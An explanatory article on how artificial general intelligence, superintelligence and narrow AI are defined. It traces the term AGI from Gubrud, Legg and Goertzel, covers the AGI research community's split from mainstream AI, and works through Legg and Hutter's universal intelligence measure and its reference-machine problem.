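# Definitions of Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence, and How AGI Groups Set Themselves Apart from Narrow AI

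## What do narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across most mental tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all mental domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Narrow AI is built or trained for a limited set of tasks, and its competence does not transfer to others.

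None of the three terms has an agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list eight definitions from forecasting and industry alone, and they describe AGI as a family of related concepts. (Their report, for the research organisation RAND, is itself largely the work of language models under human review.)

### Narrow AI, and a program that does not fit

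A chess engine is the standard example of narrow AI. It takes a position on the board, works through possible continuations and returns the move it rates highest. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any human but cannot play draughts or draft a letter. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI in the 2000s, writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that if the context or the required behaviour changes a little, a person usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did.

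Stockfish also shows that a system can be strong without being general. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places systems on a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches a target level. Performance rises from "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). The paper classes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as virtuoso narrow AI and Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI. A system that was both superhuman and general would be ASI.

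A large language model is harder to classify. Its developers train it to predict text, and it can then translate, summarise, write code and answer exam questions without being reprogrammed for each task. It therefore lacks Goertzel's sign of narrowness. But its abilities are uneven in a way that an educated person's are not. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored GPT-5, which OpenAI released that year, on ten kinds of mental ability. They gave it full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. They judged the AI of 2025 narrower than a well-educated person, though far better at some specific tasks.

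Morris and colleagues had run into the same difficulty two years earlier. They put language models in both columns of their grid, as competent narrow AI for tasks such as short essays and simple code, and as emerging AGI overall. Later writers loosened the scheme. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. This seems the better approach for language models, because one can test how many kinds of task they handle, and how well, even though there is no clear answer to whether they are "general".

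### Human-level AI, strong AI and transformative AI

Human-level AI is an older name that many writers use as a synonym for AGI. However, "general" refers to the range of tasks a machine can do, while "human-level" refers to how well it does them. A system could handle a very wide range of tasks and be mediocre at all of them, and Deep Blue passed human level at chess without being general. Some surveys of researchers use a third name, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

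*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition. It argues that people differ in ability, culture, schooling and access to tools, and that nobody has fixed a standard set of tasks, a way of adding up abilities or a budget of resources for the comparison. It therefore treats the phrase as a sociological comparison, not a definite property of a machine. The objection is fair when "human-level" is used alone. It is weaker against a definition that specifies a population and a percentile within it, although somebody still has to choose both.

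"Strong AI" began as a term in the philosophy of mind. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. To attack the strong claim, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for matching some symbols to others. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

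Critics answered that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, does understand. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* describes many other objections from philosophers. Most definitions of AGI avoid this dispute because they concern what a machine can do, so a machine could meet them without settling whether it has a mind. Many later writers cause confusion by using "strong AI" to mean AGI and "weak AI" to mean narrow AI.

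Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for the funder Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defining it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system might lack many human abilities. For example, a system that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up science enough.

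The comparison with past revolutions has caused confusion. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what a "comparable" change would be, and Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" was so common. Karnofsky had tried to prevent this with a second, more detailed definition. One way for AI to satisfy it is to be able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs in 2016, or for over half of the world's wages, without human help and at about the cost of human labour. That version describes an ability, so it depends less on AI's effect, and he noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

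Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people tend to conflate when they use such terms: a capability first exists, companies build it into widely used products, and society measurably changes. Most definitions of AGI concern the first event, and transformative AI concerns the third, which can come much later. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after initial adoption, though software can spread much faster than electric motors did.

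### The choices every definition must make

Anyone who defines AGI settles seven matters, sometimes by leaving them out.

1. The comparator is the group of people against whom the machine competes. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult, and expressly not the pooled knowledge of all such adults. Some forecasters use the best professionals in each field. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which comes close to what others call superintelligence.

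2. The task set is the range of tasks on which the machine must succeed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of almost any cognitive task that humans can do. OpenAI's Charter limits the range to "economically valuable work", and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that tasks picked for their economic worth are only a subset, so the result is not general. A wider range has its own problem: Goertzel thinks unlimited generality is probably impossible with realistic resources.

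3. The threshold is how well the machine must perform, and on what share of the tasks. The median on most tasks is a far lower bar than the 90th percentile on all of them.

4. A definition may count only what a system can already do, or it may require the system to learn new tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, gives the reason for caring: a large but fixed repertoire is weak evidence of adaptability. The reverse holds too, since fast learning within one small family of tasks is weak evidence of breadth.

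5. Some definitions require the machine to act without supervision. OpenAI's Charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems". Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance and generality, which leaves room for an AGI that people keep under close direction.

6. Physical work may or may not count. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it because they want to measure a mind and not its motors or sensors. In the Levels grid physical ability adds to generality without being a condition of it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. For *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, leaving out tasks such as walking is another failure of generality.

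7. Cost and speed are easy to forget. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of their score and leave out cost. They keep a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, physical ones included, more effectively and more cheaply than people.

### One system under eight definitions

Suppose a company builds a system called System K. It outperforms 95 per cent of professionals at programming, and is about as good as the median skilled adult at writing and other desk work. It retains nothing from one week to the next, so a colleague's correction on Friday is lost by Monday. Someone has to check its work every few hours. It has no body, and a day of its work costs twice a human's daily wage.

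Under a lenient definition, AGI is a system that performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks that people do at a computer. System K meets this definition. Each row below changes only one part of it.

| Choice changed | New requirement | Verdict on System K |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Match the median professional in each occupation | Not AGI: outside programming it is only as good as the median skilled adult |
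| Task set | Programming tasks only | Expert narrow AI |
| Threshold | Reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Not AGI: only its programming is that good |
| Learning | Retain and build on last week's work | Not AGI |
| Supervision | Work for a month with nobody checking | Not AGI |
| Physical work | Do most manual jobs as well | Not AGI |
| Cost and speed | Cost no more than a human worker | Not AGI, until the price halves |

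System K is the same machine in every row, so people who disagree about whether it is AGI may still agree on every fact about it. Another test of its programming would not bring them closer to agreement.

Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. The price of computing can fall without changing what a system can do, so a judgement based on cost is a poor guide to intelligence. The memory requirement is more fundamental. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, only 100 per cent signifies AGI, and memory storage makes up a tenth of the score, so System K could not score above 90. They discuss a nearly identical case and call the condition a form of "amnesia". Because a high total would hide it, they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. An engineer might answer that System K could keep its notes in a database and look them up on Monday. Hendrycks and colleagues reject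 this solution, arguing that retrieving stored facts is no substitute for the integrated memory that real learning needs. Someone who cares only whether the work gets done could reasonably accept the database.

Wording affects forecasts to a similar degree. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the "full automation of labor".

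### Families of definition

Most published definitions belong to one of five families, though some borrow from more than one. Formal definitions include the equation for intelligence written by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Learning-based definitions, such as the AI researcher François Chollet's, measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. Ability-based definitions draw on the study of human cognition, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a new taxonomy for them because existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Work-based definitions include the one in OpenAI's Charter. Definitions in contracts and statutes can set any condition the parties or legislators choose. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered counting an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit,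 and they object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

| Family | What meets the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A high value on a mathematical measure of success across environments | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Learning-based | Gaining new skills from little prior knowledge and experience | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency |
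| Ability-based | Matching people on tests of many mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues' well-educated adult |
| Work-based | Doing most of the work that people are paid for | OpenAI's Charter |
| Legal | Satisfying the conditions in a statute or contract | The reported $100 billion profit condition |

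## Where did the term AGI come from, and what did it set apart?

The aim behind AGI is about half a century older than the name. The founders of AI research wanted machines with the full range of human mental abilities, and they called this "artificial intelligence". By 2000, most people working on AI were building systems for one kind of task at a time. A small group still pursued the original aim and wanted a name that would distinguish its work.

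### The founders' aim and the turn away from it

In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) gave the field its name. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought ten men could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months.

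The conjecture covers intelligence as a whole, but the plan of work lists separate problems, so both groups that later quarrelled over the field could claim to be following the proposal.

Herbert Simon, who took part in the Dartmouth study, made the most famous early forecast when he predicted in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had some grounds for optimism, because he had written the General Problem Solver with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. This program compared its current situation with its goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated the process. The same procedure worked on logic exercises and puzzles because the programmers had separated the solving method from the description of the problem. But someone had to write that description for every new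 problem, and on realistic problems the number of possible sequences of steps grew far too fast for the program to search.

Simon's 1985 deadline passed with nothing close to what he had predicted. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction* (2012), list the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s among the attempts at general intelligence whose failure made most AI researchers wary of such ambitions. Funding also shrank in Britain after the mathematician James Lighthill gave the Science Research Council a damning report on AI's progress in 1973. Narrow problems were easier to defend to funders because progress on them could be scored. From the late 1980s, the American defence research agency DARPA gave competing speech-recognition teams the same recordings and compared their error rates, so anyone could see whether the field had improved since the previous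 year.

Many researchers thought this change made AI a proper science. Wang and Goertzel quote the standard textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig praise researchers for relying "on rigorous theorems or hard experimental evidence rather than on intuition".

Some of the field's founders disagreed. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on AI since the 1960s, complained in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that the field had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" with narrow expertise. Ten years later he called for "educable" systems that would start with a few built-in abilities and learn the rest. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011) adopted that passage as a statement of their own goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. *Wired* reported in 2003 that Minsky had told an audience at Boston University that AI had been "brain-dead since the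 1970s", and that graduate students were wasting years soldering robots instead of making them smarter.

McCarthy's complaint was more technical. In *From Here to Human-Level AI* (2007) he wrote that slow progress had led many researchers to redefine AI mistakenly, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI. He distinguished problems in which the designer decides beforehand which facts can matter from everyday situations in which almost any fact could matter. In chess, only the position and the rules matter, but someone planning a journey may have to account for a strike, a sick child or a lost passport. Researchers who work only on the first kind of problem leave a human to select the relevant facts, which McCarthy thought a human-level machine would have to do itself.

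The founders' charge was not entirely fair to their colleagues. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into AI during its first sixty years, and that their lack of success shows only that the goal is very hard. But a researcher can be drawn to AI by that goal and then spend a career on edge detection in images. The claim by Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that AI "all but abandoned" its core subject describes researchers' daily work better than their hopes.

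### Who coined "artificial general intelligence"?

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology that year. He feared that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and could take the place of a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation.

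Gubrud cared about whether such systems could replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and said they need not be conscious or resemble a brain. People get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight, and he thought this had limited how fast countries could arm themselves. His definition is thus close to the work-based family of definitions, but includes military work as well as economic work. It had no visible effect on AI research at the time.

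The phrase entered the field separately, about five years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love it but soon found it better than the other suggestions. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

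He and Pennachin also considered "strong AI", which the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. They objected that it implied other people's systems were "weak", which seemed insulting, and odd for Deep Blue, a very strong chess player. They also objected that Searle had already given the phrase a different meaning in philosophy. "AGI" had the advantage of a visible link to "AI" and to the *g* factor, the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

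Goertzel admits that each word in the new name is questionable. "Artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real system is completely general, and outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is.

InTechnology, a podcast from the chip maker Intel, also credits the entrepreneur Peter Voss, introducing him as one of three people who helped coin the term. Voss certainly used it early, in the title of an essay that the Kurzweil Library reproduces in *Essentials of general intelligence*. The accounts are compatible if "coining" includes adopting and promoting a word as well as thinking of it. On the evidence available, Gubrud used the phrase first, Legg came up with it again, and Goertzel did most to spread it.

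### A separate community

Springer published the collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) in November 2006. The editors said they were naming a body of work that had never had a name. They set this work apart from "run-of-the-mill" AI research because it was "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". This describes what the researchers intended to build, so any researcher could meet the description by changing plans.

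In May 2006, about 40 people met for a two-day workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. An annual conference began at the University of Memphis in March 2008. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* launched in 2009 with Pei Wang of Temple University as editor, and the AGI Society registered as a non-profit organisation in 2011. Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, still updated), explains that the researchers organised their own meetings because mainstream AI did not widely accept their view of intelligence.

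The subject had a poor reputation. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz reports that Legg recalled how, around 2007, other researchers considered anyone who talked about general AI eccentric at best and possibly deluded. Even so, AGI researchers were never completely separate from mainstream AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for the field, sponsored several of the early AGI conferences, and Google hosted the one in 2011, where Norvig spoke.

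In a 1983 article, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this sort of activity "boundary work", meaning the way scientists describe their work to separate it from something else and so gain authority, resources or independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who changed his description of science to set it apart from different rivals. He stressed that it was practical and based on observation when his rivals were clergymen, but theoretical and pursued for its own sake when they were engineers. Both descriptions had some truth in them.

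AGI researchers were doing boundary work when they called other AI "run-of-the-mill". Wang reports that many of them see AGI as simply the original AI, with a "G" added because problem-specific work had "co-opted" the old label. Mainstream researchers drew their own boundary when they praised rigour and dismissed their critics as dreamers. Gieryn's idea explains why both sides cared so much about a word, but to judge whether the two kinds of research really differed, we need the criteria that the AGI researchers proposed.

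### What was supposed to make AGI research different?

The central criterion for AGI research was designing a whole system from the start. A conventional project would improve one component, such as a speech recogniser, perhaps in the hope that somebody would later combine it with others. Wang and Goertzel write that most AGI researchers thought combining components this way could not produce general intelligence. These researchers wanted a blueprint, usually called an architecture, showing how perception, memory, reasoning and action would work together.

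They also expected competence to carry over from one domain to another. In their introduction to the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, published in 2007, Wang and Goertzel used AGI to mean a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". They rejected the idea that "general" meant a machine that could solve all problems, which is how critics often read it. On their account, a newly built AGI might be as useless at medicine as a newborn child, but it could learn medicine.

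The learning had to happen without a programmer's help. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson to health care, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and score new data by hand. They compare this to brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

The first requirement on its list is therefore that a system should not need reprogramming for new tasks. In an earlier list, the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray had required a "fixed structure for all tasks". Adams and colleagues relaxed this to let a system change its own structure, even dramatically, as long as no programmer made the changes. They also required "incremental, online learning", meaning the system keeps learning while it works.

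Wang's own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), shows how a design can try to satisfy these conditions. Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or time, so it must draw conclusions that later experience may overturn. NARS stores beliefs as simple statements, such as "ravens are black", and attaches two numbers to each. The first is its frequency, *f*, the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The second is its confidence, *c*, which depends on how much evidence there is:

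*f* = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

Here *w*⁺ is the amount of supporting evidence, *w* is the total amount of evidence, and *k* is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS has observed four ravens, all black. The frequency is 4/4 = 1 and the confidence is 4/5 = 0.8. If it then observes a white raven, the frequency falls to 4/5 = 0.8, but the confidence rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, because the system has more evidence. Confidence approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a belief can always be revised.

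NARS uses a small set of rules to derive new beliefs from old ones. Given that robins are birds and robins fly, for example, it can conclude with low confidence that birds fly, because its evidence covers only one kind of bird. It never has time to follow every line of reasoning, so it favors tasks and beliefs with higher priority and can give its best answer so far whenever someone asks.

None of the rules is specific to birds. The same rules would apply to symptoms and diseases, so NARS needs new experience to handle a new subject, but not a new program. In that sense, NARS meets the AGI researchers' criteria by design. But rules that can be applied to any subject may not produce good results in every one. The General Problem Solver also separated its method from its subject matter, and it was of little use outside small, well-defined problems.

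Other members of the community worked differently. Goertzel's OpenCog framework combines several techniques in one architecture and relies on what he calls "cognitive synergy", in which different processes help one another when they get stuck. The LessWrong Wiki's *Artificial general intelligence* records a use of "AGI" for only this mixed style of design, which would exclude Wang's work because he relies on one kind of reasoning for everything. According to Wang and Goertzel, the field was held together by a shared attitude that AI is one problem and that researchers could work on it directly now.

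### The mainstream's answer, and the AI effect

Many AI researchers thought it was too early to pursue general intelligence. On this view, vision and speech had to come first, because an architecture has little to integrate if the machine cannot recognise a cup. Specialised systems also tended to be better at any given task, and Voss conceded that flexibility carries a "hefty efficiency price". Some sceptics went further. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in *Skeptic* magazine, the computer scientist Peter Kassan argued that the whole quest was futile.

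The most damaging objection to AGI research was that its progress was hard to measure. A speech recogniser has an error rate, but it was far from clear what number would show that OpenCog was closer to general intelligence this year than last, so a funder in 2009 had good reason to prefer speech recognition. AGI researchers knew about the problem. Adams and colleagues, who met at a 2009 workshop to draw up a roadmap for the field, report that they began with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination. They found nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers, and they named the lack of a common framework for comparing results as the greatest obstacle to progress. They responded by placing seven test scenarios along a path modelled on child development, from infancy to adulthood, but left the routes between them open.

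Mainstream researchers also complained about unfair standards. Under the "AI effect", people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) gives the best-known version, which he attributes to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Chess is the usual example. People had treated it as a test of intellect for decades, but after Deep Blue beat Kasparov it was easy to say that chess had never been a real test of it, as O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* recalls. If every success becomes "narrow" in retrospect, the field can never make progress towards general intelligence.

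Citing the AI effect is a fair reply to someone who said that chess required general intelligence and changed their mind in 1997. It does not answer the criticism that Deep Blue could only play chess, which would have been true even if Deep Blue had lost. We can tell whether critics invented a criterion to exclude a machine by checking whether they stated it before the machine existed. AGI researchers had published their requirements by 2011, so we can apply them to later machines.

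### Did the boundary hold?

The most general systems of the following years came from deep learning, the branch of mainstream AI that trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play many games, label images, chat and operate a robot arm. Large language models then became useful for far more than Gato was, and none of the early AGI architectures has matched their range.

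| Criterion | Deep Blue | NARS | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system instead of joined components | One special-purpose system | Yes, one set of reasoning rules | Yes, one trained network |
| Competence across domains | No | Possible by design | Yes, though unevenly |
| New tasks without reprogramming | No | Yes, through new experience | Often, from instructions or a few examples |
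| Continued learning during use | No | Yes | Very limited |

Neither side had predicted this well. The AGI researchers were right that general ability would not come from bundling a chess program with a speech recogniser. But most of them also expected to need a design for the whole mind, and the builders of language models had no such design. They trained a network to predict text, and it gained many abilities from that one task. The mainstream was right to favour measurable problems, since next-word prediction is easy to measure. But it expected vision, speech and reasoning to be solved separately and then joined together, which is not how language models came about. Companies now do some of this joining when they add search tools and stores of notes to their models.

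Wang's classification shows that the old boundary is a poor guide to method. He sorts AGI projects by their goal and by how they are built, and he puts ChatGPT in the same group as his own system, NARS. Projects in this "unified" group extend a single core technique. OpenCog is not in the group, so in how it is built, ChatGPT is closer to NARS than OpenCog is.

He also includes ChatGPT in his list of AGI projects but leaves out Watson and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, because they were not clearly oriented towards AGI. This judgement about purpose is awkward in AlphaGo's case, since Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, co-founded DeepMind, and the company's goal was general intelligence when it built the program. By then DeepMind was pursuing the AGI community's goal with mainstream methods, so AGI research could no longer be separated from mainstream AI by its people or techniques.

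The requirement for continued learning has held up better. A language model can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but its network normally stays the same until its developers train it again. This is why GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

Many early AGI researchers therefore do not accept that language models are what they meant. In an interview with UX Magazine, *Decentralized AI is the future*, Goertzel said that bigger language models do not quite give you AGI, though they may make many jobs obsolete. Wang objects that the media and large companies have led people to treat "AGI" and "language model" as the same thing. These researchers already listed incremental, online learning as a requirement in 2011, eleven years before ChatGPT, so they did not invent it to exclude language models. That counts against seeing their position as another case of the AI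 effect, even though others have since delivered much of the generality they had asked for.

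## Can general intelligence be given a formal definition?

Early AGI researchers lacked a common measure of progress, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into the phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that phrase into an equation.

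Pei Wang and François Chollet define intelligence by how a system learns. Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI tests, on which the leading AI companies now compete.

### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. Its environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward between 0 and 1, and the agent then chooses an action.

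Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. Someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. If the guess is right, the player keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess. Chess, exams and mazes can be described in the same way.

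The universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results over every environment a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity.
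- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally, so they have to be weighted. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

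Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32.

| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5/4 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.153 |

Agent A scores higher overall because the simple environment counts eight times as much as the complex one, even though Agent B copes with both and has the better unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.5. A's lead of 0.4 in the simple environment becomes 0.1 after weighting, while B's lead of 0.8 in the complex environment becomes only 0.025.

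The same weighting explains why Deep Blue scores badly. Chess takes a long program to describe, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue collects little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. This learner would be hopeless at chess but better than chance in a huge number of simple environments, so its universal intelligence is higher. That agrees with the ordinary judgement that Deep Blue is narrow. The result for agents A and B is harder to accept, since A is the one with the gap in its abilities.

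Humans might not do very well either. Legg and Hutter expect people to master extremely simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialised for handling input from human senses, and they leave open whether some learning algorithms would outscore humans. At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

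### Can anyone use the measure?

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so nobody can calculate Υ for a real machine. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could build a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern.

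A practical test could run the agent in a sample of environments and use a computable substitute for complexity, such as a measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) built a prototype of such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The defence works for the definition, but anyone who runs such a test has to choose the sample and the substitute, and different choices could change how the same two machines rank.

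The more serious problem is that complexity depends on the programming language. The shortest description of an environment may take 2 bits in one language and 5 in another. Legg and Hutter call the idealised computer that runs the language the reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes every complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a string whose shortest description takes millions of bits, but it matters a lot for the simple environments that dominate the score. If a second machine swapped the two complexities in the example, agent A would score about 0.053 and agent B about 0.241, so B would rank as more intelligent.

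Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that for any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, there is some reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like.

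The construction uses a world that behaves normally while the agent sits still, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. The reference machine is chosen so that this world has an extremely short description and therefore gets nearly all the weight. Sitting still is then close to the best possible policy. With a similar construction, AIXI can score close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" without a natural choice of machine.

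One proposal for excluding such contrived machines is to accept only those that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. But Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. An earlier attempt by Markus Müller to find a uniquely natural machine also failed. In practice, most people would agree that a computer designed to favour idleness is a silly choice, so the measure still makes sense for comparing agents that differ enormously. It cannot objectively rank two capable systems with different strengths, which is the comparison people usually want.

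*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A learner who prefers simple hypotheses may well do better than one who does not, but it doesn't follow that most of an intelligence score should come from simple environments.

### Does intelligence mean seeking reward?

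The formula represents every goal as collecting reward. Legg and Hutter think this is only a minor restriction because the environment can be set up to reward winning a game, proving a theorem or finding food, much as an animal trainer uses the same treats to teach different tricks. They admit that this is artificial, since the real world has no built-in rewards and people's pain and pleasure arise inside the body. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the world and rewards the agent. They include this system in the environment for convenience, because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever.

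Ng (*On the Definition of Intelligence*, 2025) objects that the scheme fits generative AI poorly, since a program that produces pictures has no obvious environment or goal. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. The score depends on how well a chosen set of judges can tell the new examples from the originals. If human judges cannot tell a program's drawings from real frames by the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the program counts as intelligent with respect to that style.

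The objection shows that reward is an unnatural way to describe some systems, but not an impossible one. One could treat the judges' verdict as the reward, and Ng shows how to express reward-seeking in his own terms. His definition also leaves the user to choose the concepts and the judges, which makes it easier to apply to one kind of task but less useful for determining how general a system is.

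### Is full generality possible?

The 1997 "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready seem to rule out general intelligence. They show that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. A method that does better than guessing on some problems must do worse on others. For example, if every continuation of a sequence is equally likely, someone who sees a pattern in 2, 4, 6, 8 is no better at predicting the next digit than someone who picks at random.

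Legg and Hutter answer, correctly, that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. If simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, a method that looks for simple patterns first will do better overall. But this reply makes generality depend on the weights. The theorems allow a machine to be general relative to some view of which problems are likely or important, and the trouble with reference machines shows how much its generality can depend on that view.

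### Definitions based on learning

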